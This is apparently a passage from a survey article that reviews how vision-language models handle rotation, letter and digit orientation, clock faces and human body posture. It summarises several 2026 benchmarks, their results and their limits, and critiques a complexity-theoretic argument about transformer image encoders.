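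The model struggled even when it did not have to plan rotations. When advised to view an object from all round, it could ask for up to 20 snapshots in a row and look for one that matched the target, but its accuracy was still 52.5%. It often failed to pick out a matching snapshot and went back to describing the stack in words, for example as a 2 by 2 plate with one more cube attached. Some errors may also have occurred because no snapshot showed the exact target angle. When the model planned its own rotations, it used the tool to inspect the objects from various sides, but the researchers never saw it confirm a match by turning one object until it looked like the other.

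The experiment relies largely on one model, for which the researchers had tuned the prompt. GPT-5.4 scored 45–52% in three runs. Gemini 3 Pro had not finished after 12 hours, and Grok 4.1 Fast wrote its commands in the wrong format, so their results would reflect how well they followed the procedure more than how well they handled rotation.

### Which way and how far

Hayashi and Hirata also tested the smallest step in the process. They showed GPT-5.2 two pictures of an object, rotated 15 degrees in the second, and asked the model for the direction and angle of the rotation.

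| True rotation | Model's answer |
|---|---|
| Left 15° | Right |
| Right 15° | Right |
| Up 15° | Right 30° |
| Down 15° | Up |
| Clockwise 15° | Right 30° |
| Anticlockwise 15° | Up |

Only one of the six answers was correct, and the model may have got it by habit, since it said "right" four times. For the downward turn, it explained its answer by saying that the top of the object was visible, which describes one picture, not the change between the two. The researchers also asked four image generators to draw an object turned 30 degrees to the left. All four drew it in its original position.

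Six trials are very few, but a larger test supports the result on angles. In *Rotated, but How Far?*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) took photographs of 73 products on a turntable and used them to make 2,109 questions about turns around the vertical axis. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Question | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3-VL-8B | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the object turned? | 97.9 | 99.6 | 100.0 |
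| By less than, exactly or more than 90°? | 40.3 | 37.0 | 93.3 |
| By a small, medium or large angle? | 53.1 | 40.7 | 88.9 |
| By which exact angle, from a list? | 34.6 | 24.7 | 56.5 |
| Which picture shows the object after a given turn? | 37.5 | 32.8 | 87.2 |

The models almost always noticed that an object had turned, but they did little better than chance (33.3%) on the next two questions. People also found exact angles hard, but their errors tended to be small, such as mistaking 30 degrees for 45.

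The models' errors had a different pattern. Three open models chose 0, 90 or 180 degrees in 92–100% of their answers, although the true angle was often different, such as 30 or 135 degrees. They did the same without the pictures, so the bias comes from a language prior for these angles. The pictures did help them recognise when an object had not turned, which accounts for nearly all their advantage over guessing.

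Some information about the angle did reach the language model. A probe on the internal numbers just before the answer sorted turns into small, medium and large considerably better than the models' answers did. The probe was hardly better than the models at finding exact angles, so that information was weak. The researchers then trained a small decoder to read the rough angle from the image encoder and passed its estimate to the model as text. Average accuracy over the test's eight tasks rose by 8–13 points in three models.

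The newest models still struggle to combine direction and angle over many steps. *RoTA-Bench* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives a model the silhouette of an object at a target angle and a view of the same object at another angle. At each step, the model picks one of three axes, a direction, and a turn of 1, 5, 10 or 30 degrees, then sees the new view. It succeeds if, within 48 steps, the overlap between the current and target silhouettes reaches 90% of the total area they cover together.

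Twenty undergraduates did 20 tasks each and solved all of them. GPT-5.6-Sol, the best model, solved 17% of 100 tasks, GPT-6 Astra solved 10%, and Claude Opus 5 solved none. GPT-5.6-Sol chose a direction that could bring the object closer to the target in 58.75% of its moves, compared with 53.78% for a program that moved at random and 83.91% for the students.

One cause is that the overlap between the silhouettes sometimes has to get worse before the object can reach the right position. Ma and colleagues wrote a program that always chose whichever turn most increased the overlap, and it solved only 39% of the tasks. Another program, which always reduced the true angle to the target, solved them all. In positions that both the students and GPT-5.6-Sol had reached, 19.4% of the model's moves improved the overlap but took the object further from its target, compared with 10.9% of the students'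 moves.

Recent models score higher on some other rotation tests. GPT-6 Astra answered 72.29% of the rotation questions in *Ropedia Xperience 2* (2026) correctly, compared with 56.63% for GPT-5 and 27.71% for GPT-4o. But Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 69.88% on the same questions, and it was barely above chance on the 3D rotation task of SpatialViz-Bench. The high scores therefore reflect that set of questions more than progress since 2025. Answering one question about a scene is also easier than making a series of accurate turns.

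### Whether a fixed-depth encoder can represent rotation

These results could reflect a lack of suitable training, which more data would fix, or a limit in the design of the encoder. Lyu, Liu and Yan (2026), in *On the Intrinsic Limits of Transformer Image Embeddings in Non-Solvable Spatial Reasoning*, argue for a limit in the design. They start from a strict definition of what it means to represent rotation. Let I be a picture of an object, g · I the picture after rotation g, and E the encoder. They require that

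E(g · I) = ρ(g) E(I),

where ρ(g) is a matrix that depends on the rotation but not on the picture. Rotations then chain together. After g₁ and then g₂, the encoder's numbers are ρ(g₂) ρ(g₁) E(I).

The rotations of an object about a fixed point form a group called SO(3), so any two of them combine into another rotation, and each has a reverse. The order of rotations in space matters. If you tip an upward-pointing arrow a quarter-turn towards you, then turn it a quarter-turn clockwise as you see it, it ends up pointing at you. If you do the clockwise turn first, the arrow points right, and tipping it towards you leaves it there.

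Order matters for some flat movements too, but in a weaker way. The commutator of two changes g and h is g⁻¹h⁻¹gh, which amounts to no change if their order makes no difference. The commutators of all the slides and turns of a flat picture generate a group that contains only slides. Slides can go in any order, so their commutators generate only the change that does nothing. A group that shrinks to nothing in this way is called solvable. SO(3), the group of rotations in three dimensions, is not solvable because it contains the group A₅, the 60 rotations that leave a regular 20-faced solid looking the same. The commutators of A₅ generate all 60 rotations again, so repeating the process never removes them.

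The next part of the argument concerns how much computation a list of rotations requires. The word problem for a group is to decide whether a list of N changes, done in order, brings an object back to its start. One way to solve it is to combine neighbours in pairs, so that eight rotations become four, then two, then one. This takes three rounds for eight rotations and about log₂ N rounds for N rotations. NC¹ is the class of problems that circuits of simple gates can solve with a depth that grows in proportion to log N. TC⁰ is the class that circuits can solve with a depth that stays the same however long the input is, using a reasonable number of gates that can each count many inputs at once.

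In 1986, David Barrington proved that the word problem for any finite non-solvable group, such as A₅, is as hard as any problem in NC¹. Other researchers have shown that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can compute only functions in TC⁰. Lyu and colleagues conclude that such an encoder cannot meet their definition for SO(3) in a single pass, because it would have to solve a problem outside TC⁰.

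The conclusion depends on TC⁰ being strictly smaller than NC¹. Complexity theorists widely expect this, but no one had proved it when the paper appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026.

A more serious problem lies in the step from rotations to pictures. The word problem is hard because a circuit has to multiply together a list of N rotations. An image encoder instead receives one picture of the outcome, with the same number of pixels whether the object has turned twice or two thousand times. Lyu and colleagues grant that the encoder sees only the final state, and infer that its output must contain the result of the whole multiplication, but the picture it receives already contains that result. To solve a word problem with the encoder, someone would first have to draw the object after all N rotations, which requires doing the multiplication. For one asymmetric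 object and the group A₅, there are only 60 pictures to tell apart. The argument applies better to a model that receives a list of rotations in words and has to give the outcome in a single pass.

Even there, the theorem concerns exact answers for lists of any length. A large enough network of fixed depth could still give a good approximation, or an exact answer for lists up to some fixed length. SpatialViz-Bench only requires choosing between a few options. The theorem does not apply to tests that use only quarter-turns, because the 24 rotations of a cube form a solvable group.

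Step-by-step reasoning also weakens the limit. A language model runs its network again for every token it writes, so its total computation grows with the length of its reasoning. Lyu and colleagues accept this in theory, but reply that small errors would compound. If each step enlarged the error by 5%, it would be 1.05²⁰ ≈ 2.7 times as large after 20 steps. This objection is fair for a model that keeps an approximate image of the object, but weaker for one that writes down exact positions, such as which face of a cube is on top, because exact positions do not drift.

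Lyu and colleagues also tested three types of encoder on pictures of scanned statues and other objects. They trained linear probes to predict how a single movement changes the encoder's numbers, then applied the probes repeatedly to predict the result of longer sequences. The table gives the prediction error after 5 and 20 movements. An error of 0 is a perfect prediction, and 1 is no better than always predicting the average.

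| Movements | ViT-Base | DINOv2-Base | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slides | 0.06 / 0.15 | 0.09 / 0.19 | 0.03 / 0.09 |
| Slides and turns in the plane | 0.34 / 0.45 | 0.22 / 0.34 | 0.22 / 0.31 |
| Turns in space | 0.75 / 0.88 | 0.60 / 0.75 | 0.65 / 0.84 |

The order of difficulty fits the theory, and larger versions of the encoders did only slightly better. However, the difficulty appears even with a single movement, when there is no sequence to compute. In DINOv2, a linear map explained about 79% of the variation after one slide but 32% after one turn of 30 degrees in space. Unlike sliding, turning an object in space also reveals surfaces that the first picture did not show, so the three kinds of movement differ in more than their algebra.

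Hayashi and Hirata's results from VGGT, a transformer trained to recover camera positions from pictures, are hard to reconcile with a strict limit. In tests with cube stacks, VGGT identified every turn to the left or right, in 30-degree steps around the full circle. It failed on extreme tilts and on most turns of more than 30 degrees in the plane of the picture, which are rare in the upright photographs it trained on. It found the correct rotation for 41 of 80 pairs of views from the 3D rotation problems. The language model with the rotation tool found it for 14, with up to 12 attempts at each pair.

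## Symbols: the shapes of letters and digits

The symbol questions in PerceptualQA are about digits, letters and Chinese characters that are turned, flipped or cut, like the shapes in its geometry questions. Any model in the test can read a 7, place it between 6 and 8 and use it in a sum. But on the symbol questions, the best model scored 44.75%, while the students scored 93%. Larger models did only slightly better than small ones. Llama 3.1 scored 27.50% with 8 billion parameters and 37.00% with 405 billion, where guessing would give 25%. Training on text develops the ability to read a symbol far more than the separate ability to know its outline.

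### A token has no outline

Before a language model processes text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens (words, parts of words or single characters) and replaces each token with its number in a fixed list. In GPT-2's list, the digit 1 is number 16 and the digit 7 is number 22. These numbers follow the order of the characters in ASCII, an old computing standard, so they don't reflect that a handwritten 1 can look like a 7.

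The model then looks up a vector for each number. Training adjusts the vector to help predict the text that follows. The vector for the digit 7 comes to reflect that 7 follows 6 and that a week has seven days, because such facts affect which words appear nearby. The digit's shape, with one stroke across the top and another running down from its right end, almost never affects those words.

A person reading a printed page sees the outline of every 7, but a model trained on text can learn that outline only from descriptions such as handwriting lessons, phrases like "T-junction" and drawing code that lists the coordinates of lines. Nearly all of these describe the symbol upright. A vision-language model (VLM) also receives pictures of letters, but because its training rewards predicting the words, a photograph of a street sign mainly teaches it which token goes with which shape.

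### Turning a 7 by arithmetic

The information a model needs can be very small. Take the question about a 7 turned 45 degrees anticlockwise, and measure directions as angles anticlockwise from the right, so that right is 0°, up is 90°, left is 180° and down is 270°. In a 7 with a vertical stem, one stroke runs left from the top right corner (180°) and the other runs down from it (270°). The opening faces halfway between them, towards the lower left:

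(180° + 270°) / 2 = 225°.

Turning the digit adds 45 degrees to every direction:

225° + 45° = 270°,

which is down, the correct answer. Most typefaces slant the stem, but this doesn't change the result. If the stem runs towards 250°, the opening faces 215° before the turn and 260° after it, and down is still the nearest of the four options.

Only the first step requires knowing what a 7 looks like, which a single sentence of text could describe, and the remaining steps are addition. A text-only model can therefore answer the question without an image if it recalls the two strokes and has room to write out the steps.

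Some errors happen at the first step. Yang and colleagues also asked which way the bottom part of a 3 opens if you cut the digit in half horizontally. Both curves of a 3 open to the left, and the cut doesn't turn them, so the answer is left. No model got this right on the first run. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered "up" and compared the piece to the bottom half of a sideways heart. That answer would be correct for a 0. Since the question involves no rotation, the model must have had the wrong outline or failed to use the right one.

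### Reading a string and predicting how it turns

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Yet Unpredictable*, tested reading and rotation on the same material. They used the characters b, d, p, q, 6 and 9 because a half-turn swaps b with q, d with p, and 6 with 9. From these they made 342 strings of one to five characters. A half-turn also reverses the order of the characters, so 6b becomes q9.

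The researchers asked the nine open VLMs in the study to read each string from a picture, then to say what someone would read after turning that picture upside down. For the models that accept plain text, they repeated both questions with the string typed out. The table gives accuracy in per cent for four of the models.

| Model | Picture: reading | Picture: predicting the half-turn | Text: reading | Text: predicting the half-turn |
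|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 99.42 | 0.29 | 92.11 | 1.17 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.27 | 2.05 | 100.00 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3.5-VL-9B | 96.20 | 2.34 | 100.00 | 2.34 |
| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | 95.32 | 6.14 | 100.00 | 3.22 |

The best result on the half-turn was 21 correct strings out of 342 (6.14%). Even this overstates the ability, because some strings, such as 69 and bq, look the same after a half-turn, so a model that copied its input would get at least six right (1.75%).

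When the string was 6b, the models' most common wrong answer was b6. They reversed the order, which a model can do with tokens alone, but didn't turn the characters themselves. Explaining the rule in the prompt, including that each character changes into its turned counterpart, didn't help, and the best score with that prompt was 3.22%.

The low scores on typed strings show that the image encoder can't be the whole cause. The models were small, though, and were told to output only the string, so they couldn't work through the characters one by one. Larger models that can reason before answering do much better on a related task.

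### Imagining letters and combining them

*Artificial Phantasia*, by McCarty and Morales, sets that task with imagined letters and shapes. The arithmetic used for the 7 also works for its umbrella example. A capital D has its flat side on the left (180°) and its curve on the right (0°). Turning it 90 degrees to the left moves the flat side to the bottom (270°) and the curve to the top (90°), which makes a dome. A J attached to the bottom centre forms the handle. The instructions never mention an umbrella, so the model must also recognise what a dome with a hooked stick looks like.

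Other items are more elaborate. One is a butterfly made from two capital Bs, with the left one mirrored, the two joined along their vertical lines and a small v on top. Another uses three letter o's and a v, which people may reasonably see as balloons, a bouquet or an ice cream. The hardest include a computer mouse made from an S, a C, a horizontal line and a D.

The 100 participants heard the instructions as recordings, so that the sight of a printed letter wouldn't influence the one they imagined. They could replay the recordings but weren't allowed to draw. Another 376 people then rated how well each answer described a picture of the intended object, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("completely"). These raters gave high marks to literal answers, such as "bd" for a b pressed against a d, so McCarty and Morales also rated every answer, and their ratings make up half of each score.

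GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro scored above the human average of 2.85, but GPT-5 did so only at its two higher reasoning settings:

| Reasoning setting | GPT-5's average score |
|---|---|
| Minimal | 2.04 |
| Low | 2.53 |
| Medium | 2.97 |
| High | 3.35 |

Memorised answers are unlikely to explain the scores, even on the 12 items that McCarty and Morales adapted from an experiment published in 1989, because no model solved all 12.

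### Whether the imagery is in words or pictures

Psychologists have long disagreed about what happens when a person imagines an umbrella in this way. On the pictorial view, the person forms something like a picture and inspects it. On the propositional view, the person works with statements, such as "the flat side is now at the bottom". The letter task seemed to support the pictorial view, because people usually can't tell what the object is until the last step. McCarty and Morales propose three explanations for how a language model could do it:

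- **Pure propositional imagery.** A model trained only on text reasons with statements about shapes, all of which it learned from text.
- **Propositional imagery with visual and linguistic priors.** A model trained on pictures as well has absorbed facts about appearance that may not be available in text, but it stores them in a form close to language.
- **Pictorial imagery.** The model forms something like an internal picture and reads the answer from it.

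The researchers conclude that the leading models rely on propositional reasoning. One reason is that longer reasoning, which consists of text, raised the scores. Another is that generating an image at each step lowered o3's score and made no significant difference to GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.0 Flash.

The human results also count against the idea that the task requires mental pictures. One of the 100 participants reported no mental imagery, a condition called aphantasia, and had the fifth-highest score. Overall, participants with more vivid imagery did no better (the correlation was −0.17 and not significant). But aphantasia may affect only some kinds of imagery. McCarty and Morales discuss evidence that imagining how an object looks and imagining where its parts lie are separate abilities, and that people with aphantasia often keep the second. A language model might likewise learn spatial layout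 from text without forming anything like a picture.

The result with generated images is weak evidence about how o3 represents shapes, because o3 called a separate model, GPT-image-1, to draw them. Image generators are also poor at following this kind of instruction. In *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding*, Güzelant, Sunagad and colleagues (2026) asked four older generators for clocks showing particular times. Both hands were within 6 degrees of the right position in fewer than 1% of the pictures. The generators mostly drew familiar arrangements such as 10:10.

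*It's Always 10:10* (2026) reports the same bias in newer generators. In a pilot with 52 generators, 41% of the readable images had every clock at 10:10. In six images, the generator wrote the requested time on the dial as text but left the hands at 10:10, without converting the time into angles. Errors were less frequent when the researchers also supplied a reference picture. If o3's drawings had similar faults, they would have misled it.

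The two propositional explanations are also hard to tell apart. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro both accept pictures, and their makers publish little about their training. The open models allow a cleaner comparison, but the text-only Qwen3 and the multimodal Qwen3-VL both scored too close to the scale's minimum of 1 to settle the question.

No open model reached the human average, not even DeepSeek R1, which reasons at length, or gpt-oss-120b, which the researchers ran at its highest reasoning setting. McCarty and Morales say they don't know why. Reasoning at length was not enough without something else that the leading proprietary models had, which could be size, training data or both.

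### Why the two tests give different results

Models scored far below people on symbols in PerceptualQA, but the best models scored above people on the imagination task. This is partly because PerceptualQA tested older models. Similar models also did badly on the imagination task, where GPT-4.1 averaged 2.12 and Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 1.91.

The effect of reasoning length is clearest because McCarty and Morales varied it within one model. PerceptualQA's answer-first format kept the models from writing down 225 + 45 before choosing.

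The tasks also differ in how hard they are for people. The students found the PerceptualQA questions easy, but the imagination task was difficult for its participants, who had to keep up to four steps in mind without drawing. A model has the full instructions in its input throughout, so it could beat people on the imagination task and trail them on PerceptualQA with the same knowledge of letter shapes. The imagination task also gives partial credit for an answer that vaguely resembles the intended object, whereas on PerceptualQA, answering that the 7 opens to the left instead of down earns nothing.

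PerceptualQA's symbol scores are therefore a poor guide to how well large reasoning models handle letters described in words. The half-turn results from 2026 confirm that the scores still give a fair idea of how well smaller models that answer immediately do.

### Rotated letters in pictures

A model shown a picture of a character has to read the outline accurately, but doesn't have to recall it. In *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026) showed models two pictures of characters and asked whether rotating the first could produce the second. Half of the pairs showed the same character, turned by 10 to 90 degrees, and half showed different characters, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The characters came from a printed typeface, handwritten English, and Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters in 50 scripts, some of them rare. The table gives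 accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Printed English | Handwritten English | 50 scripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89.32 | 68.27 | 76.90 |
| GPT-5.2 | 74.25 | 67.84 | 75.55 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 65.81 | 55.98 | 56.64 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 50.11 | 50.00 | 51.01 |

When the printed letters weren't rotated, all six models in the study answered every question correctly. When the letters were rotated, most of the models' errors came from rejecting true matches. GPT-5.2 correctly rejected 95% of the different printed letters but accepted only 53% of the rotated copies.

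Some of these errors seem to reflect caution more than inability. In Malayalam script, GPT-5.2 accepted 34% of the rotated copies. With two worked examples in the prompt, it accepted 85%, while its correct rejections fell only from 94% to 91%. But Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't improve, and several other models began saying yes too often.

Qiu and colleagues argue that models recognise letters instead of comparing their outlines. A test that varied character size supports this. When asked whether a large and a small character were the same, every model scored above 98% on printed English letters but only 74–83% on the 50 scripts, although the geometry is the same in both. The rotation scores fit less well, because GPT-5.2 did about as well on the 50 scripts as on printed English. We would expect it to do worse on the 50 scripts if it depended on familiar letters.

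Vision-language models can read symbols well when they face one direction and badly when they face another. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) tested commercial models on eye charts in which every symbol faced the same way. All the models scored 88–100% on the charts facing right. In their fast modes, GPT scored 96.6% on the chart facing up, but Claude and Gemini scored 0%. Claude, in the same mode, read every symbol correctly on the chart facing down. Guessing among four directions would give a score of about 25%, so a score of 0% means that a model consistently misread the symbols. Allowing the models to reason raised Claude's score on the upward-facing chart to 35.1% and Gemini's to 6.8%.

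### Clock faces

An analogue clock carries its information in angles alone. At h hours and m minutes, the minute hand stands 6m degrees clockwise from the 12, and the hour hand stands

30 × (h + m/60)

degrees clockwise from it. At 4:40 the hands are at 240° and 140°. Someone who confuses them, or misjudges one by 30 degrees, gets a different time.

Alek Safar released ClockBench, a test with 180 clock faces, in September 2025. Five people read the clocks correctly 89.1% of the time. According to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score of the models, 13.3%, and GPT-5 scored 8.4%.

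Progress since then has been fast. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the top model's score as 50.1% and contrasts it with the gold-medal score that Google's Gemini Deep Think achieved at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Illingworth's *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs* (2026) reports that the best score had reached 66.7% by September 2026. That model still misread a third of the clocks, about three times as many as people did.

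Reasoning didn't help with clocks as it had with imagined letters. Changing the reasoning budget made little difference at launch, and on an older leaderboard in ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, models built for quick answers scored higher than their reasoning counterparts. Qwen3-VL-235B scored 39.4% in its standard version and 14.4% in its reasoning version. GPT-5 Chat scored 32.8%, and GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting scored 11.1%. The paired versions also differ in training, so reasoning may not explain the whole gap. A likely explanation is that a model reasoning in writing can add 45 to 225 correctly but can't correct an angle that it misread from the picture. With imagined letters, the instructions already give the positions in words.

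The errors may also come from a shortage of suitable training pictures. Fu, González and colleagues (2025), in *Have Multimodal Large Language Models (MLLMs) Really Learned to Tell the Time*, think training sets probably contain few clocks showing different times. When they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to read clocks, its skill carried over only partly to other kinds of clocks.

Researchers who need accurate clock readings still check the newest models' answers. Güzelant and colleagues chose GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 for their results on ClockBench and used them to read the clocks in generated pictures. Because such models are unreliable on precise geometry, the researchers also used a program trained only to read clocks and had three people independently read a subset of the pictures.

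## The body: hands, posture and movement

Unlike a letter, whose strokes all follow the same rotation, a body changes shape as it moves because its parts are connected by joints that bend. Raising the upper arm also moves the forearm and hand, while bending the elbow moves only the forearm and hand. To work out where a fingertip ends up, a model has to apply the rotation at the shoulder, then those at the elbow, wrist and finger joints, accounting for how each one moves the joints after it.

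A person's left and right are defined from their own point of view, not the viewer's, so a woman's right hand appears on the left of a photograph taken from the front and on the right of one taken from behind. People also know about bodies from feeling where their own limbs are, and models don't get that feeling from text or pictures.

GPT-4o, the best model, scored 54% on the body questions in PerceptualQA. The students, who all reported good health and no relevant impairments, scored 90%.

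### A swinging leg

One body question that defeated every model on the first run asks how the distance between the knee and the hip changes while someone whips a leg through the air. The options are that it decreases, stays essentially the same, increases, or decreases and then increases. The thigh bone joins the two joints and doesn't change length, so the distance stays the same. With the hip at (0, 0) and a thigh 45 centimetres long, swinging the thigh by an angle φ from the vertical puts the knee at

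(45 sin φ, −45 cos φ),

which is 45 centimetres from the hip for every φ.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered that the distance decreases because the leg flexes. Flexing does bring the ankle closer to the hip. If the shin is 40 centimetres long and the angle at the knee is κ, the distance from hip to ankle is

d = √(45² + 40² − 2 × 45 × 40 × cos κ),

or 85 centimetres with a straight leg and about 60 with the knee at a right angle. The model's answer would have been correct for the ankle.

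The question about elbows and hips with the hands behind the back also has a short solution. The elbow is lowest when the upper arm hangs straight down, and even then it is around waist height, so the elbows of someone standing upright are above the hips whatever the hands do. A model can state that the thigh bone runs from hip to knee and still miss what follows from that, especially when it has to choose an option before reasoning, as the models in this test did.

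### The joints of a hand

A hand's many joints take up a small part of a picture. *HandVQA* (Sayem, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) uses three existing collections of hand pictures labelled with the 3D positions of 21 points on each hand, such as knuckles and fingertips. A program generated more than 1.6 million multiple-choice questions from these positions, without human annotators.

To describe how far a finger bends, the program takes a joint j and its two neighbours a and b on the same finger and calculates

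θ = arccos [ (a − j) · (b − j) / (‖a − j‖ ‖b − j‖) ].

Suppose one neighbour is 3 centimetres below the joint, and the other is 2 centimetres above it and 1.5 centimetres towards the palm. Then θ = arccos(−6 / (3 × 2.5)) ≈ 143°. The program labels angles below 105° "bent completely inward", those from 105° to 150° "bent inward", those from 150° to 170° "bent slightly inward", and larger angles "straight". This finger is therefore "bent inward", and straightening it by 7 degrees would change the correct answer to "bent slightly inward".

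The program also sorts the distance between two joints into "close to", "spread from" and "spread wide from". Three more question types cover whether one joint is left or right of another, above or below it, and in front of or behind it. The program leaves out pairs whose positions barely differ in the direction being compared. It then samples up to five questions of each type per picture and fills in sentence templates, using the false statements as the wrong options.

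Sayem and colleagues tested three open VLMs, each with 7 billion parameters: LLaVA Mistral, DeepSeek Janus Pro and Qwen2.5-VL. They then fine-tuned each model separately on each collection and tested it on other pictures from the same collection. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy, in per cent, across the three models and three collections.

| Question | Chance | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
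|---|---|---|---|
| Angle of a joint | 25.0 | 23.4–42.5 | 54.6–74.4 |
| Distance between joints | 33.3 | 13.2–45.6 | 80.9–90.8 |
| Left or right | 50.0 | 43.0–51.0 | 76.7–97.1 |
| Above or below | 50.0 | 48.5–66.3 | 80.1–98.8 |
| In front or behind | 50.0 | 40.9–61.7 | 70.2–96.8 |

Before fine-tuning, the models often gave the same answer whatever the picture showed. Qwen2.5-VL answered "close" for 93% of the pairs that were "spread" and 91.3% of those that were "spread wide", which is why it scored below chance on distance. On angles, all three models mostly answered "bent slightly inward".

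The models did worse on angles in the collection filmed from the first-person viewpoint, which Sayem and colleagues attribute to a bias towards seeing hands from outside. The habit of answering "bent slightly inward" could also explain the drop. A model that always gives that answer is right only as often as joints are slightly bent, so it would score lower on a collection with fewer such joints. The questions also use anatomical terms such as "distal interphalangeal joint" (the one nearest the fingertip), and a model may see a finger correctly but not know which joint the term refers to.

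The large gains suggest that the models lacked practice with such questions. The models improved least on questions about angles. Sayem and colleagues suspect this is because their fine-tuning left the image encoder unchanged, and these questions depend on finer detail than the others. They did not test this by training the encoder too.

Two new tasks tested whether the training had taught the models more than the fixed sentences. In the first, the models had to choose the right description for photographs of people making 34 gestures, such as a heart or a peace sign. Qwen2.5-VL improved from 71.86% to 82.19%, and LLaVA from 57.42% to 69.58%. In the second, the models had to name what a pair of hands was doing in a first-person video, such as taking cappuccino out of a coffee box. Qwen2.5-VL improved only from 80.26% to 82.89%, probably because the objects in view reveal much of the answer,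 which leaves less for knowledge of hands to add. The training for both tests also included a small set of general instructions, so the gains may not come from the hand questions alone.

### Following a body in first-person video

*SOMA* (Tashkovska, Ouerghemi and colleagues, 2026) tests knowledge of the whole body with video from head-worn cameras. The wearer's body is mostly out of view, so a viewer has to infer posture and movement from the hands, the objects they touch and the motion of the camera. The benchmark, published in October, has 1,632 four-option questions on 12 tasks.

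Gemini 2.5 Flash drafted most of the questions from existing written descriptions of the videos. Four models then answered the drafts without the video, and the researchers removed the 45.9% that at least two models got right. A human reviewer checked the rest against the video and a 3D reconstruction of the wearer's body. The team wrote the counting questions manually.

Five people each answered all the questions, taking about 93 hours, or more than three minutes per question. They averaged 68.5%, while the best of the 37 models, the open Qwen3.6-27B, scored 50.0%. The table shows accuracy in per cent on nine of the tasks. The "best model" column gives the highest score any model achieved on each task.

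| Task | Humans | Best model | Human lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting repetitions of a movement | 88.9 | 43.6 | 45.3 |
| What follows one occurrence of a repeated event | 67.4 | 42.0 | 25.4 |
| How the two hands work together | 78.3 | 53.0 | 25.3 |
| Direction of movement | 66.3 | 46.4 | 19.9 |
| Which hand performs an action | 90.5 | 74.6 | 15.9 |
| Opposite movements, such as pushing and pulling | 86.1 | 71.4 | 14.7 |
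| Overall posture | 61.9 | 53.0 | 8.9 |
| What one body part is doing while another acts | 50.3 | 51.4 | −1.1 |
| Next action after the clip ends | 34.5 | 44.5 | −10.0 |

Counting shows the largest gap, which may be partly because people watched the whole clip while the models had 16 still frames. For a clip of average length (35.6 seconds), that is one frame every 2.2 seconds, and someone chopping carrots can make several cuts in that time. In line with this, 24 of the 37 models undercounted more often than they overcounted. But increasing the number of frames from 16 to as many as 64 added at most half a point to the average over the whole benchmark, and 84.4% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's wrong counts were too high.

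More reasoning didn't reliably help either. Tashkovska and colleagues compared 12 models with and without extended reasoning. Five improved by at least a point, all of them Qwen models, and the others stayed about the same or got worse. Qwen3.8-27B reached 50.9% when prompted to reason step by step, slightly above the best score without such a prompt. The 37 models included Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Luna, but not GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1, which beat people on questions about tabletop photographs.

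The researchers collected 200 questions that both Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4 31B had answered incorrectly and had two other models classify the errors in Qwen's and Gemma's written reasoning. The classifiers agreed on 80% of cases. On questions about posture, limbs and movement, the most common error was misreading the wearer's own body. For example, Gemma described the wearer as lifting clothes off a sofa when the wearer was throwing them onto it. Misidentifying objects and answering from expectation were less common.

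### When people have to guess too

People lose their lead on the last two tasks in the table because the video doesn't contain the answer. In a question about what the legs are doing while the hands wash a plate, the legs are often outside the picture. The next action hasn't happened when the clip ends. Human vision is no advantage here, so people have to rely on what usually goes together or what usually comes next. Models have learned a great deal about these patterns from text and video.

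The models' lead on these tasks is weak evidence that they understand bodies better than people do, though, because it compares the best of 37 models with the average of five people. Most of the models scored below people on both tasks. Accuracy was also low for both people and models. On the next-action task, where guessing would give 25%, people scored less than 10 points above that level and the best model less than 20.

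Humans again do better than the models when the evidence is visible but brief or spread over time, as in counting. The results suggest that the models are worse at following a body through a video than at guessing what bodies usually do.

People also sense the position of their limbs through their muscles and joints. Tashkovska and colleagues tested whether a similar signal would help a model by fine-tuning two open VLMs on 28,596 questions about 110 hours of video, with and without a recording of the wearer's body movements. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

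| Input | Qwen3-VL-8B | InternVL3.5-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Video, no fine-tuning | 35.39 | 35.20 |
| Body movement only | 28.21 | 29.54 |
| Video | 41.49 | 41.42 |
| Video and body movement | 42.44 | 41.93 |

Fine-tuning on video added about 6 points, and the movement data added at most 1 more. The recording gave the position of the body at every moment, so missing information about posture can't be the only obstacle. However, the design was basic. A separate, fixed network encoded the movements, and the 8-billion-parameter models may not have fully learned to use its output.

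### The right-hand bias

Models showed a clear bias on SOMA's questions about which hand the wearer used. The 37 models averaged 78.8% accuracy when the correct answer was the right hand and 44.3% when it was the left. People did about equally well on both, with 89.8% for the right hand and 92.7% for the left.

Confusion about frames of reference is unlikely to explain this. In first-person video, the wearer's right hand usually enters from the right side of the picture, so the wearer's left and right match the viewer's. Confusing the two frames would also affect both hands equally.

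The video changed some of the models' answers, since they can have answered "right hand" in at most 55.7% of the cases where the answer was the left, compared with 78.8% where it was the right. But they needed less evidence to say "right" than to say "left". One wrong answer in the error analysis shows how a model can come to favor one hand. Qwen3.8-27B noted that both hands were active, then chose the one it expected to be doing the work.

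Tashkovska and colleagues trace the bias to training data. About 90% of people are right-handed, so videos and their descriptions contain far more right-handed actions, and a model that can't tell which hand is used does well by guessing "right". The evidence is indirect because it comes from the pattern of answers, not from a count of hands in the training data. The filter that removed easily guessed questions probably didn't create the bias. If the models answering without video tended to guess "right hand", the filter would have removed the easiest right-hand questions and made the bias look smaller.

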